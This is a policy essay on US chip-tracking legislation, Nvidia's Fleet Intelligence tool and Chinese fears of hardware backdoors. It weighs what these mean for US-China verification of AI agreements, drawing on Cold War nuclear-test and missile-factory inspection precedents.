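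According to Rehman, the bill offers about four kinds of mechanism and lets Commerce choose which to use, and one is enough. Inspectors could count the chips on site, the company could vouch for where they are, or the chip could send a location signal when it came online. The bill could therefore take effect without requiring any chip to report its own location. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents this flexibility as a strength because audits also work for data centres that are cut off from the internet.

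The bill's deadlines have become longer since 2025. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic mechanisms, and the revised one allows a year. Commerce would then have until two years after enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them if it wished. If the bill becomes law this month, the stronger mechanisms might not be in place until December 2030.

Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise ones, so a smuggler could move the evidence before inspectors came. Commerce could keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, but would not have to. Rehman wants Commerce to keep this record because it could help verify a treaty later.

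The record would be incomplete at best, because the duty applies only to chips that go abroad. A chip in Virginia would need no mechanism and would not be listed. American inspectors would therefore start with a good deal of information about Nvidia's overseas customers, while Chinese inspectors would have none about the American data centres they most wanted to check.

The chip industry opposed the bill on other grounds. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund replied that working prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also objected that the trade associations wanted proof that the technology worked worldwide before anyone could deploy it, and that nobody could supply such proof.

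In an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". By his account they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed the story. Foster sponsors the bill and has an obvious interest in the claim, but it fits what the company has since done with its own software.

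If Foster is right, the Chinese regulator was more accurate about tracking in July 2025 than the American trade association was eight months later. His account does not cover the regulator's more serious allegation, that Nvidia could shut chips down remotely.

In July 2026 Senate leaders were preparing to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence act, along with two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that congressional leaders could publish the text within days.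 Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act is now likely to become law.

If it does, the first American law on chip tracking will come in the same package as a ban on selling China the best chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that together they would deny China chips and chipmaking equipment and tag "any chip that leaves the United States".

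### Nvidia's own tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers could use to monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool is free and uses cryptography to check that a chip is intact (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses the tool's records in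 its audits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*).

More than 100,000 chips already run the tool, which is still small next to even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggling into China.

In 2025, Nvidia denied having hidden means to access or control its chips. Fleet Intelligence does not contradict that denial, because customers know they are running it and Nvidia has described it as a reporting tool. Nvidia has also published the tool as open source. A Chinese engineer could learn from the code what the program collects, but not what the chip's firmware does or who else holds the signing keys.

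The timing of Nvidia's announcement probably interested Beijing more than the code did. Nvidia had long opposed tighter controls, according to Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg. It announced the new rule a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress about chips reaching China. Huang had earlier said there was "no evidence" of such diversion, according to the CAIS Action Fund. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told senators on 3 December that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

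At the same hearing, Scott told Huang that "Allegiance to this country is not negotiable" and asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Chinese officials asked to rely on Nvidia's signed reports from Virginia could quote the chairman of a Senate committee saying that the company must be loyal to the United States.

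### Is a location report a backdoor?

Supporters of the bill reply that location checks are not a backdoor, and they are right that a public law requiring them does not create a hidden function. The CAIS Action Fund adds that chips already send out data about their temperature and power use, so adding location would be a small software change.

A location check that did nothing else would have been almost harmless to a Chinese company with legally bought H20s. It would have confirmed that the chips were in China, as their licences allowed.

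But the licences could change. In April 2025, Washington abruptly moved to stop China from buying the H20, a chip it had been buying legally for more than a year. After that, a list of H20 locations that had seemed like routine paperwork a month earlier would have looked like a list of enforcement targets.

The supporters' reply is accurate about the present bill, but Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, wants to go further. In the November interview, he said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be verified before a chip could connect. This is close to the idea he described to Reuters in 2025, and it is the kind of control that the Chinese regulator complained about.

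### Objections to tracking and objections to controls

Chinese officials complain about American chip policy often, but they seldom mention tracking. The summons of July 2025 was about tracking and remote shutdown. Their statements in the second half of 2026 have mostly been about something else:

- In July, after reports that the three bills would go into the defence act, the Chinese embassy in Washington told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, also warned of damage to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.
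- On 12 November a reporter asked about a Chinese university that had reportedly bought several H200s despite the controls. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, did not know of the case but objected to "discriminatory lists" and an overstretched idea of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).
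- The next day a Bloomberg reporter asked whether American efforts to stop Chinese companies from using computing power abroad broke the trade truce. Mao answered that China opposed the abuse of export controls, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported.
- On 17 November another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the new American rule on remote access "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026).

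In Liu's statement, the embassy did not bring up backdoors again, even though the Chip Security Act was one of the three bills in question. Beijing may worry less about tracking now that it has turned down the chips that would include it, or the embassy may have chosen to attack the two harsher bills.

China's objection to the export controls and its suspicion of American hardware need different remedies. Chinese engineers would still want to know what was inside an American verification device if the United States lifted every control, and Chinese diplomats could still object to the controls even if those engineers took the device apart and found nothing wrong.

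### What the refusals say about an agreement

It is tempting to conclude that a country which turned down the H20 over backdoors would also turn down an American verification device. That may be true, but the refusals are poor evidence for it, because China had several reasons to refuse the chips and they point to different answers about a reciprocal mechanism:

| Main reason for refusing the chips | Likely attitude to a mechanism that binds both sides |
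|---|---|
| Fear of backdoors in anything American | Refuse, unless Chinese engineers can examine it or help build it |
| Protecting Chinese chipmakers | Possibly accept, if it does not mean buying American chips |
| Bargaining | Possibly accept, for a good enough offer |
| Anger at controls meant to hold China back | Possibly accept, if the limits are equal |

All four reasons would have led China to the same decision about the H20, so the decision doesn't show which of them were behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 50% probability that China would reject a reciprocal mechanism. If China would reject one, it had a 95% chance of refusing the chips, but even if it would accept one, it might still have had an 85% chance of refusing them to help Huawei or gain leverage. The refusals then raise the probability of rejection only from 50% to 53%.

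The backdoor allegation is better evidence of distrust than the refusal, because China could have refused without making it. The security ministry's warning came ten days before the summons and covered foreign technology in general, which suggests that officials did not invent the worry for Nvidia. But the allegation had little downside for Beijing. It came during trade talks, about two weeks after Washington had offered the chips for sale, and gave officials a respectable reason to steer companies towards domestic suppliers.

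Some Chinese buyers have also acted as if they did not believe it. The university in the November reports was Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does extensive military research, and Brookings mentions other reports of military-linked institutions trying to obtain Nvidia chips. If these buyers thought Washington could read their data or switch off their machines, they would presumably look elsewhere. But they may keep the chips off the internet, and a laboratory that needs computing power does not set national security policy.

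The dispute shows how easily an imposed mechanism can come under suspicion. The regulator only had to quote American politicians about what they wanted chips to do, and did not need to find anything in the H20. Anyone who later proposed the same technology for a treaty would have to explain away years of statements by senators that its purpose was to keep chips out of China.

### Chips that American features cannot reach

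Brookings wrote in June that American companies had "exactly zero" share of China's AI chip market. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal.

Those figures cover new sales. The share of Chinese-made chips among those already running in Chinese data centres is much harder to establish, partly because smuggled sales are not publicly reported. If smuggled Nvidia chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, Chinese-made chips provided at most about two-thirds, and less once legally bought Nvidia chips are counted. Chinese-made chips would make up a larger share of the number of chips than of computing power, because each one is generally less powerful.

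The share is probably rising. The Chinese company DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and some of Huawei's rivals are designing their own chips to avoid depending on it. Huawei says that by 2031 its chips will match the performance of an advanced process planned by TSMC. This is Huawei's own forecast, but the Chinese government is evidently willing to wait.

Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly rent American chips in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia. Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act could track those chips, but not the Huawei chips in Guizhou, which an agreement would also have to cover. If Congress passes the 18-month ban on Blackwell sales, American companies will be able to get data from even fewer of the chips in China.

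## What Chinese and American experts say they could accept

In the H20 dispute, nobody offered China a part in designing the chip or a chance to inspect American data centres in return. Some Chinese and American experts have been working on what such an offer might contain. On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, twelve Chinese, American and European researchers published a joint paper on how the two countries could check each other's AI commitments.

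### The joint paper

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents verification as a way for each country to pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that the other is keeping them. Its co-authors include Lu Chuanying, a professor of international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai. The publisher, the Safe AI Forum, also hosts the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists.

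The authors draw on past cooperation to ask what is possible between the two countries and what is not. They also examine how to turn the goals of AI governance into claims specific enough to check. Much of this year's official language is far from that. No inspector could confirm that AI is "always under human control", a phrase from a speech by Xi in July that Xiao quotes. But an inspector could confirm that a particular data centre did fewer than 10²⁶ operations of training in the first half of the year. Suppose the site has 10,000 chips, and each can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The time needed to reach the limit is

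10²⁶ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 290 days. Half a year is too short, so an inspector could confirm this claim just by counting the chips, as long as nobody added more between visits.

Shih and colleagues discuss what they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to checking such claims, and regard the three as complementary. Judging by their names, the first relies on people who examine sites and records, as in the chip count, the second on mathematical evidence, and the third on equipment in and around the data centre.

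An article in Lawfare explains how a proof could work between the United States and China. One country runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result. Cryptography lets the second country confirm that the agreed program ran on the right data, without seeing the data.

China would have different worries about each approach. An American inspector could visit Guizhou without any electronics and leave with a notebook. Chinese engineers could write their own software to check a proof from Virginia, so they would not need to trust the American computer that produced it. But a proof about one computation does not show that there were no others. Undeclared work is harder to find without equipment, and an agreement that needs equipment would raise the fear of backdoors again.

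The paper says that finding arrangements both sides could accept will take more research and testing, as well as contact with public authorities and industry. It also discusses how to advance "mutually trusted R&D". This falls short of accepting a tool that one side has already built. Still, the paper treats verification between the two countries as a practical research problem, and Chinese academics are among its authors.

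Verification seems to be a fairly new subject, at least for Lu. In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (October 2025), Lu and Cai named safety governance, international standards and preventing the spread of intelligent weapons as areas with room for cooperation, but their summary did not mention verification.

### Chinese views on monitoring and foreign hardware

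Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), makes the clearest Chinese argument for verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that rivals need not rebuild trust before they cooperate, contrary to the usual advice. Dong points out that the two sides in the Cold War used seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections because they did not trust each other.

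Dong would have independent parties test models before release for dangerous abilities, such as writing attack code or deceiving people. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Others besides the developer would also hold these records, and cryptography would let outsiders check them without learning the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

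Dong, a Chinese scholar, proposes extensive monitoring of both Chinese and American companies, but only if verification is "continuous, independent and jointly designed". This condition stems from distrust of American standards. In Dong's account, American institutions write the safety standards for products that American firms build, and terms such as "frontier threshold" have given export controls "a respectable name". Dong argues that Beijing therefore cannot separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Dong also concedes that an open safety pledge would do little to reassure Washington if nobody outside could verify it.

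Dong writes about models and records and does not mention location checks, chip registries or any device inside a data centre, so the article is not an offer to host American hardware. But the objection to American standards would apply at least as strongly to an American chip feature, because Chinese experts can read a standard more easily than they can examine a chip.

The most recent explicit mention of chips comes from a meeting in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for research into methods that would let states check developers' safety claims and, in future, one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. It listed independent audits, software such as audit trails, and "hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips" as possible methods.

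Several prominent Chinese figures signed the statement, including Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Tang Jie, chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu. So some influential people in China have endorsed hardware verification in principle, though not any existing hardware. The statement called for international teams to develop and stress-test the methods, and for a wide range of governments and philanthropists to fund the research so that it would be independent.

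The next year's meeting, in Shanghai, called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", meaning actions that AI must never take, and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Its signatories included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, which puts them closer to the government than most professors are. But Washington might be less willing than Beijing to accept an international body. The two governments already disagreed about the role of bodies like the United Nations, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), and Kratsios has since rejected anything that resembles global governance.

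Much other Chinese writing on AI cooperation leaves verification out or treats it as an obstacle. In June, CISS published a collection of essays, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In it, Sun Chenghao writes that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much transparency in the near term, and that verification problems and a lack of trust further complicate arms control talks. Sun would start with less sensitive subjects. Lu's essay in the collection compares the two countries' paths to advanced AI and does not discuss verification.

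Xiao, writing in September about the official dialogue, proposed emergency contact points and a joint technical working group that would meet regularly. Neither would require one country to inspect the other. China's national vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the technology company Alibaba had banned its staff from using the model. Xiao cited the case as part of a worrying cycle of retaliation but did not suggest that experts from both countries examine the code together. In November, Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) called for the countries to work together on safety, crisis communication, technical standards and scientific research, but it did not list verification either.

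These writers may leave out the subject because they think it is premature, it is politically awkward, or they were writing about something else, so it is hard to infer opposition from the omission.

None of these writers emphasizes sovereignty either, although it is an obvious objection to foreign inspectors. China's diplomats raised a related objection in the 1990s negotiations on a nuclear test ban. They opposed letting countries use their own satellites and intelligence to trigger inspections, partly because American capabilities were far better. The final treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve an inspection. An AI agreement that relied on American-built sensors would invite a similar complaint about unequal capabilities.

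Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that came closer to an official position. Many observers took it as a statement of China's conditions, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The first was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The second was that the United States must show that any rules also bind its own companies. CCTV argued that before asking China to restrict model releases and disclose risks, Washington should investigate firms like Anthropic, publish the rules of their "identification mechanisms" and accept third-party audits.

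The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, thinks this second condition is already mostly met, citing, for example, an Illinois law that will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. That seems optimistic, because Chinese officials would still be relying on an American auditor's report about an American company. The CCTV post shows that the demand for inspection can come from the Chinese side. It also suggests that Beijing might find it easier to discuss opening its own data centres if the Americans first agreed to open theirs.

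### Americans who want the tools built now

The Americans most in favour of verification tend to be those who want to slow AI down. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until it is safe to proceed. They make verification central because the parties do not trust each other. The tools described earlier could verify the limit on training reasonably well, but the ban on research would be harder to verify because a few people can work on a new idea without a data centre.

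The subject became more prominent on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,300 people eventually signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* discusses the letter and argues that verification would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other.

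Others want the tools as a precaution. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends speeding up work on verification to enable agreements between "mutually distrustful parties". It also recommends that the United States extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. These aims are compatible for an American planner, but Chinese officials would be judging a verification device from people who openly hope to use a larger American lead as leverage over them. Dong makes a similar complaint, and a better device would not remove the problem. Involving Chinese engineers in the work early might help more.

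The Center for American Progress supports talks on pacing AI but says less about verification. Before the September talks, it proposed an emergency line, an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint presidential statement. It argued that the talks required mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. That is reasonable for talks, but if the working group agreed on a slowdown, each side would still want to know whether the other had slowed.

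### Americans who doubt that China would agree or comply

On 8 September Bessent dismissed a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His remark matters more than most of the opinions here because he leads the American side in the talks. He was predicting that China would refuse a limit, not that it would accept one and cheat. Verification tools address cheating directly, so they could help with Bessent's worry only if China were reluctant because it doubted that the Americans would comply. In that case, better evidence of American compliance might change China's position.

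Some conservatives doubt Beijing's promises in general. Before the May summit, Harding and Smith (2026) wrote in the Heritage Foundation's *The Trump–Xi Summit* that the United States should treat the meeting as "a compliance checkpoint". They were discussing the whole relationship, not AI inspections. People with this view could support strict verification or conclude that no agreement with China is worth the effort.

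Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from AI's potential to make a state much more powerful. Someone who wants the United States to have that power first would not find a limit attractive even with a perfect verification device, because the device would hold the United States to the limit too.

*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail in China, offers some evidence against the strongest doubt, that China would never let inspectors in. It points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out treaty-based inspections in China's civil nuclear industry alongside Chinese regulators, though it also warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold even national law. The nuclear precedent is limited because China, as a recognised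 nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection and does not include its weapons sites. An AI agreement that allowed the same choice would miss any data centre China chose not to declare.

### Safety work without verification

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would leave verification aside for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he says he thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible at present. He proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and the two would share information about threats and how to test for dangerous abilities.

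Some of that information could also help a rival build better AI, so Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary.

Sheehan thinks that long technical conversations reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, because that is difficult to fake. He does not expect American officials to believe whatever their Chinese counterparts tell them. Such conversations do seem to show whether a government understands a risk, but not whether it will comply with an agreement, since it could understand the danger of a training run and still go ahead with it.

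Whether that gap matters depends on the measure. If testing a model for its ability to design pathogens protects China regardless of what the Americans do, China has a reason to test and the Americans have less need to check. But each country may be willing to slow down only if the other does too. Sheehan's approach suits the first kind of measure and the letter of 28 July is about the second, so his disagreement with the supporters of verification is smaller than it looks. He accepts that working in parallel may not be enough and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. Verification tools take time to develop and test, though, so a government that waited until it needed them might not have them.

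Sheehan also thinks the Americans should walk away if China offers safety measures only in exchange for looser chip controls, because a half-hearted concession would not make AI safer. His argument is good when outsiders cannot check the measures. But if inspectors could confirm that a training run had not happened, it would matter much less whether China had held back out of conviction or in return for chips.

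### How much the experts can tell us about their governments

In the Chinese statements, scholars at leading universities publicly call for monitoring that would cover Chinese AI. Academics in China work within political limits, so the subject is evidently not forbidden. Officials have probably heard the ideas too. CISS and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. After the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists presented their proposed red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic by the organisers' account. However, no one had yet asked to inspect China's data centres, and the officials' support for red lines may not extend to inspections.

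The number of signatures also makes the agreement among these experts look more impressive than it is. The Safe AI Forum hosts the IDAIS meetings and published the November paper, and two of the paper's authors, Saad Siddiqui and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had signed the Shanghai statement in 2025. People who attend such meetings are probably keener on cooperation than their colleagues. A Chinese engineer who thought that any American device was a threat, for example, would have little reason to attend the Venice meeting.

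The decision would also involve people in other jobs, presumably including officials at China's internet regulator and Ministry of State Security. Those officials, unlike professors who recommend joint research, would be blamed if an approved device leaked information. The American experts also lack the authority to decide, since a think tank cannot promise Chinese inspectors entry to a building in Virginia.

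Asking Chinese security engineers and data-centre operators directly would be more informative, but "Would you accept verification?" is too vague a question. It would be better to describe a particular device, including who built it, what it reports and what China could inspect in return, and then change one detail at a time. If support rose sharply when Chinese engineers had helped to build the device, for instance, that would suggest that its origin was the main difficulty.

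Actions that require a government to give something up or take a risk would be even stronger evidence. For example, Beijing could send engineers from a state laboratory to test a device with American colleagues, or Washington could let Chinese specialists take one apart.

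## Cases in which states accepted a rival's instruments

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other bring measuring equipment to their nuclear test sites. In 1990 they agreed on rules that let each country take the other's equipment apart before anyone used it. Each side built its own instruments, and the host country accepted them. The Soviet Union also accepted an American X-ray machine at the gate of a missile factory. Dozens of countries have accepted one another's observation aircraft, and China has accepted American radiation detectors.

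### Measuring nuclear tests

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it for 16 years, though both said they were keeping to it.

The United States at first estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic stations outside the Soviet Union. The seismic magnitude *M* depends on the yield *q* in kilotons:

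*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + correction for local rock

*A* and *B* come from past tests of known size. The correction matters because the hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a bomb of the same size looks bigger at the Soviet sites. In 1965 an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska looked like 300 kilotons when analysts used the Nevada formula.

In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that the Soviet figures needed correcting, but they recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine, in *The Politics of Verification* (1993), blame this partial correction for the American government's accusations of "likely" Soviet violations from 1981 to 1990. Their account is not neutral, because Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan with Soviet scientists. But the Senate Select Committee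 on Intelligence, which had access to the classified evidence, also ruled out any major violation, though not a few slight ones, in *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990).

President Reagan wanted to use an American system called CORRTEX instead. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and a recorder on the surface measures how fast this happens. A bigger explosion crushes the cable faster. Engineers must place the cable carefully, because a one-metre error in its distance from the bomb changes the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

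The Reagan administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2 for seismic methods. With a factor of 2, 95% of the readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. But seismologists can do better by combining measurements of different kinds of wave. If they use *n* independent measurements, each accurate to a factor of 2, then

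combined factor = 2^(1/√*n*)

which is about 1.6 for two measurements and 1.5 for three. Stations inside the Soviet Union and a few tests of known yield would have helped further. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology.

CORRTEX also can't detect a secret test, because someone has to drill a hole beside the bomb beforehand. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a complete test ban saw this as an advantage. The longer the two countries discussed CORRTEX, the easier it would be to put off a ban that CORRTEX could not verify. So a government can promote an instrument for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Chinese negotiators might suspect the same of American tools that are good at tracking exports but poor at detecting training runs.

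At a summit in December 1987, the American and Soviet governments agreed to try the methods side by side in the Joint Verification Experiment. The experiment was meant to make it easier to agree on verification for the 1974 treaty, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). They exploded one bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, that September. Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* (2018), part of an archive on cooperation between American and Russian weapons laboratories, reports that both teams brought equipment to both sites. One American shipment contained 130,000 pounds (about 59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment, according to a caption in Lab-to-Lab's *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that the Soviets let the Americans drill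 the hole at Semipalatinsk with an American rig.

The Nevada result was awkward for the Americans because CORRTEX put their own test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, the planned yield. The CORRTEX readings were within the method's stated margin of error, so they aren't evidence that the method was bad. But because of that margin, an inspector should not treat one reading slightly over a limit as proof of cheating, even when the inspector built the instrument.

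Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. These friendships may well have helped, but the rules the two governments signed in June 1990 were written for parties that still suspected each other.

### The equipment rules of 1990

A cable close to an exploding bomb might pick up signals about the bomb's design as well as its yield, so the host had a good reason to worry about what was in the inspector's equipment. The 1990 protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) set out a procedure for this. It applied equally to both countries, and for CORRTEX measurements it worked as follows:

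1. The inspector gives at least 30 days' notice before sending a sample set of equipment. At least seven days before delivery, it provides a full inventory, operating instructions and electrical diagrams.
2. The host may examine every component. Within 45 days it says in writing what it approves and which features it rejects as intrusive, unsafe or insecure. It returns the set within 50 days of delivery, and the inspector may try again with a modified version.
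3. For each test, the inspector delivers two identical sets of the main equipment in sealed containers, at least 45 days before anyone starts installing the sensors. Both sets must match the approved design.
4. The host chooses which set the inspector will use and adds its own seals to the containers. It may take the other set away and examine it for up to 30 days with no inspectors present.
5. For the sensors and some of the cables, the host first opens both sets in front of the inspectors, mixes them and randomly divides the items into two new sets. It then chooses one of these. It may also cut up to 150 metres of cable from the set it examines.
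6. The host guards the chosen set and takes it to the test site. The inspectors may travel with it and check their seals, and each side removes its seals while the other watches.
7. If any item differs from the approved design, the inspectors remove it under the host's observation, and both sides seal it in storage.

The inspector could choose to send only one set of the seismic and geological equipment and of some supporting items. The host could then examine that set for up to 30 days before handing it over.

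The inspectors controlled their own equipment at the site, under several restrictions. They had to fit each data cable with an "anti-intrusiveness device", which blocked any signal unrelated to measuring the yield. The host supplied this device from a list that both sides had approved, and controlled its trigger once everyone had left the area. Both sides sealed the recording cabins whenever the inspectors were away. The host's staff took any photographs the inspectors wanted.

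After the explosion, the inspectors made two identical copies of the data in front of the host. The host chose one, and the inspectors kept only the other. The host could then examine the used equipment for another 30 days and erase its memory before sending it back.

With two sets, the host can examine one as thoroughly as it likes while the inspector uses the other, which the host has never had alone. If there were only one set, the host could tamper with it during a private examination, and the inspector would lose authentication. Without that examination, the host would lack certification.

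A dishonest builder could still doctor only one of the two sets, with a 50% chance that the host would use that set and examine the clean one. But the host could examine the used set afterwards and discover the cheating. If the builder doctored both sets, the host would certainly examine a doctored one and would only need the skill to recognise it. Randomly mixing items between the sets makes cheating harder still. If a trick needs three doctored items of different types in the same set, they will end up together only a quarter of the time.

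Americans wanted these protections too. In 1990, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence warned that Soviet intelligence might use the inspections to learn about American nuclear weapons. UN monitoring in Iraq later showed that this fear was reasonable. The committee called the anti-intrusiveness devices and the right to examine Soviet equipment essential, and wanted the Senate to approve any change to them. It also complained that no one had completed a full assessment of the risks at the Nevada site. A Chinese security official today would ask much the same questions about an American device as the committee asked about Soviet equipment.

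We know less about how well the rules worked in practice. The last Soviet test was on 24 October 1990, about seven weeks before the treaty came into force, so American inspectors never used the rules at a Soviet explosion. That left only the American tests in Nevada, which stopped in September 1992. The United Nations' *Treaty on the limitation of underground nuclear weapon tests* (1974) records that the two governments nevertheless amended the protocol over the following winter. The case is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree on such a procedure, but weak evidence that it would survive years of use.

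### An X-ray machine at a Soviet missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, had made one of the banned missiles, the SS-20. The treaty still allowed the factory to make the longer-range SS-25, which left by rail in a closed canister. About 30 American inspectors lived outside the gate to check that no canister contained an SS-20. Soviet inspectors had a matching post at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah.

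The United States built a large X-ray system, CargoScan, to look inside the canisters. According to an official history of the inspections, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets had to approve the system in stages before anyone could use it. They first had to accept the technical documents. Soviet engineers then had to finish the buildings, and the Americans had to deliver and test the equipment. Finally, the Soviets had to approve the equipment and the operating procedures.

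The Americans declared the system ready in February 1990, but the Soviets disagreed. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviets worried about how the powerful X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details the images might reveal. They also had questions about how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes and how the two sides would operate the machine together.

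On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The Americans measured it and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. They agreed to leave it in a building in the American compound, where both sides watched it for eight days. Lifflander remembers throwing a foam football around with the Soviet guards. Two Washington newspaper columnists claimed that the guards had drawn pistols on the Americans, which Lifflander denies.

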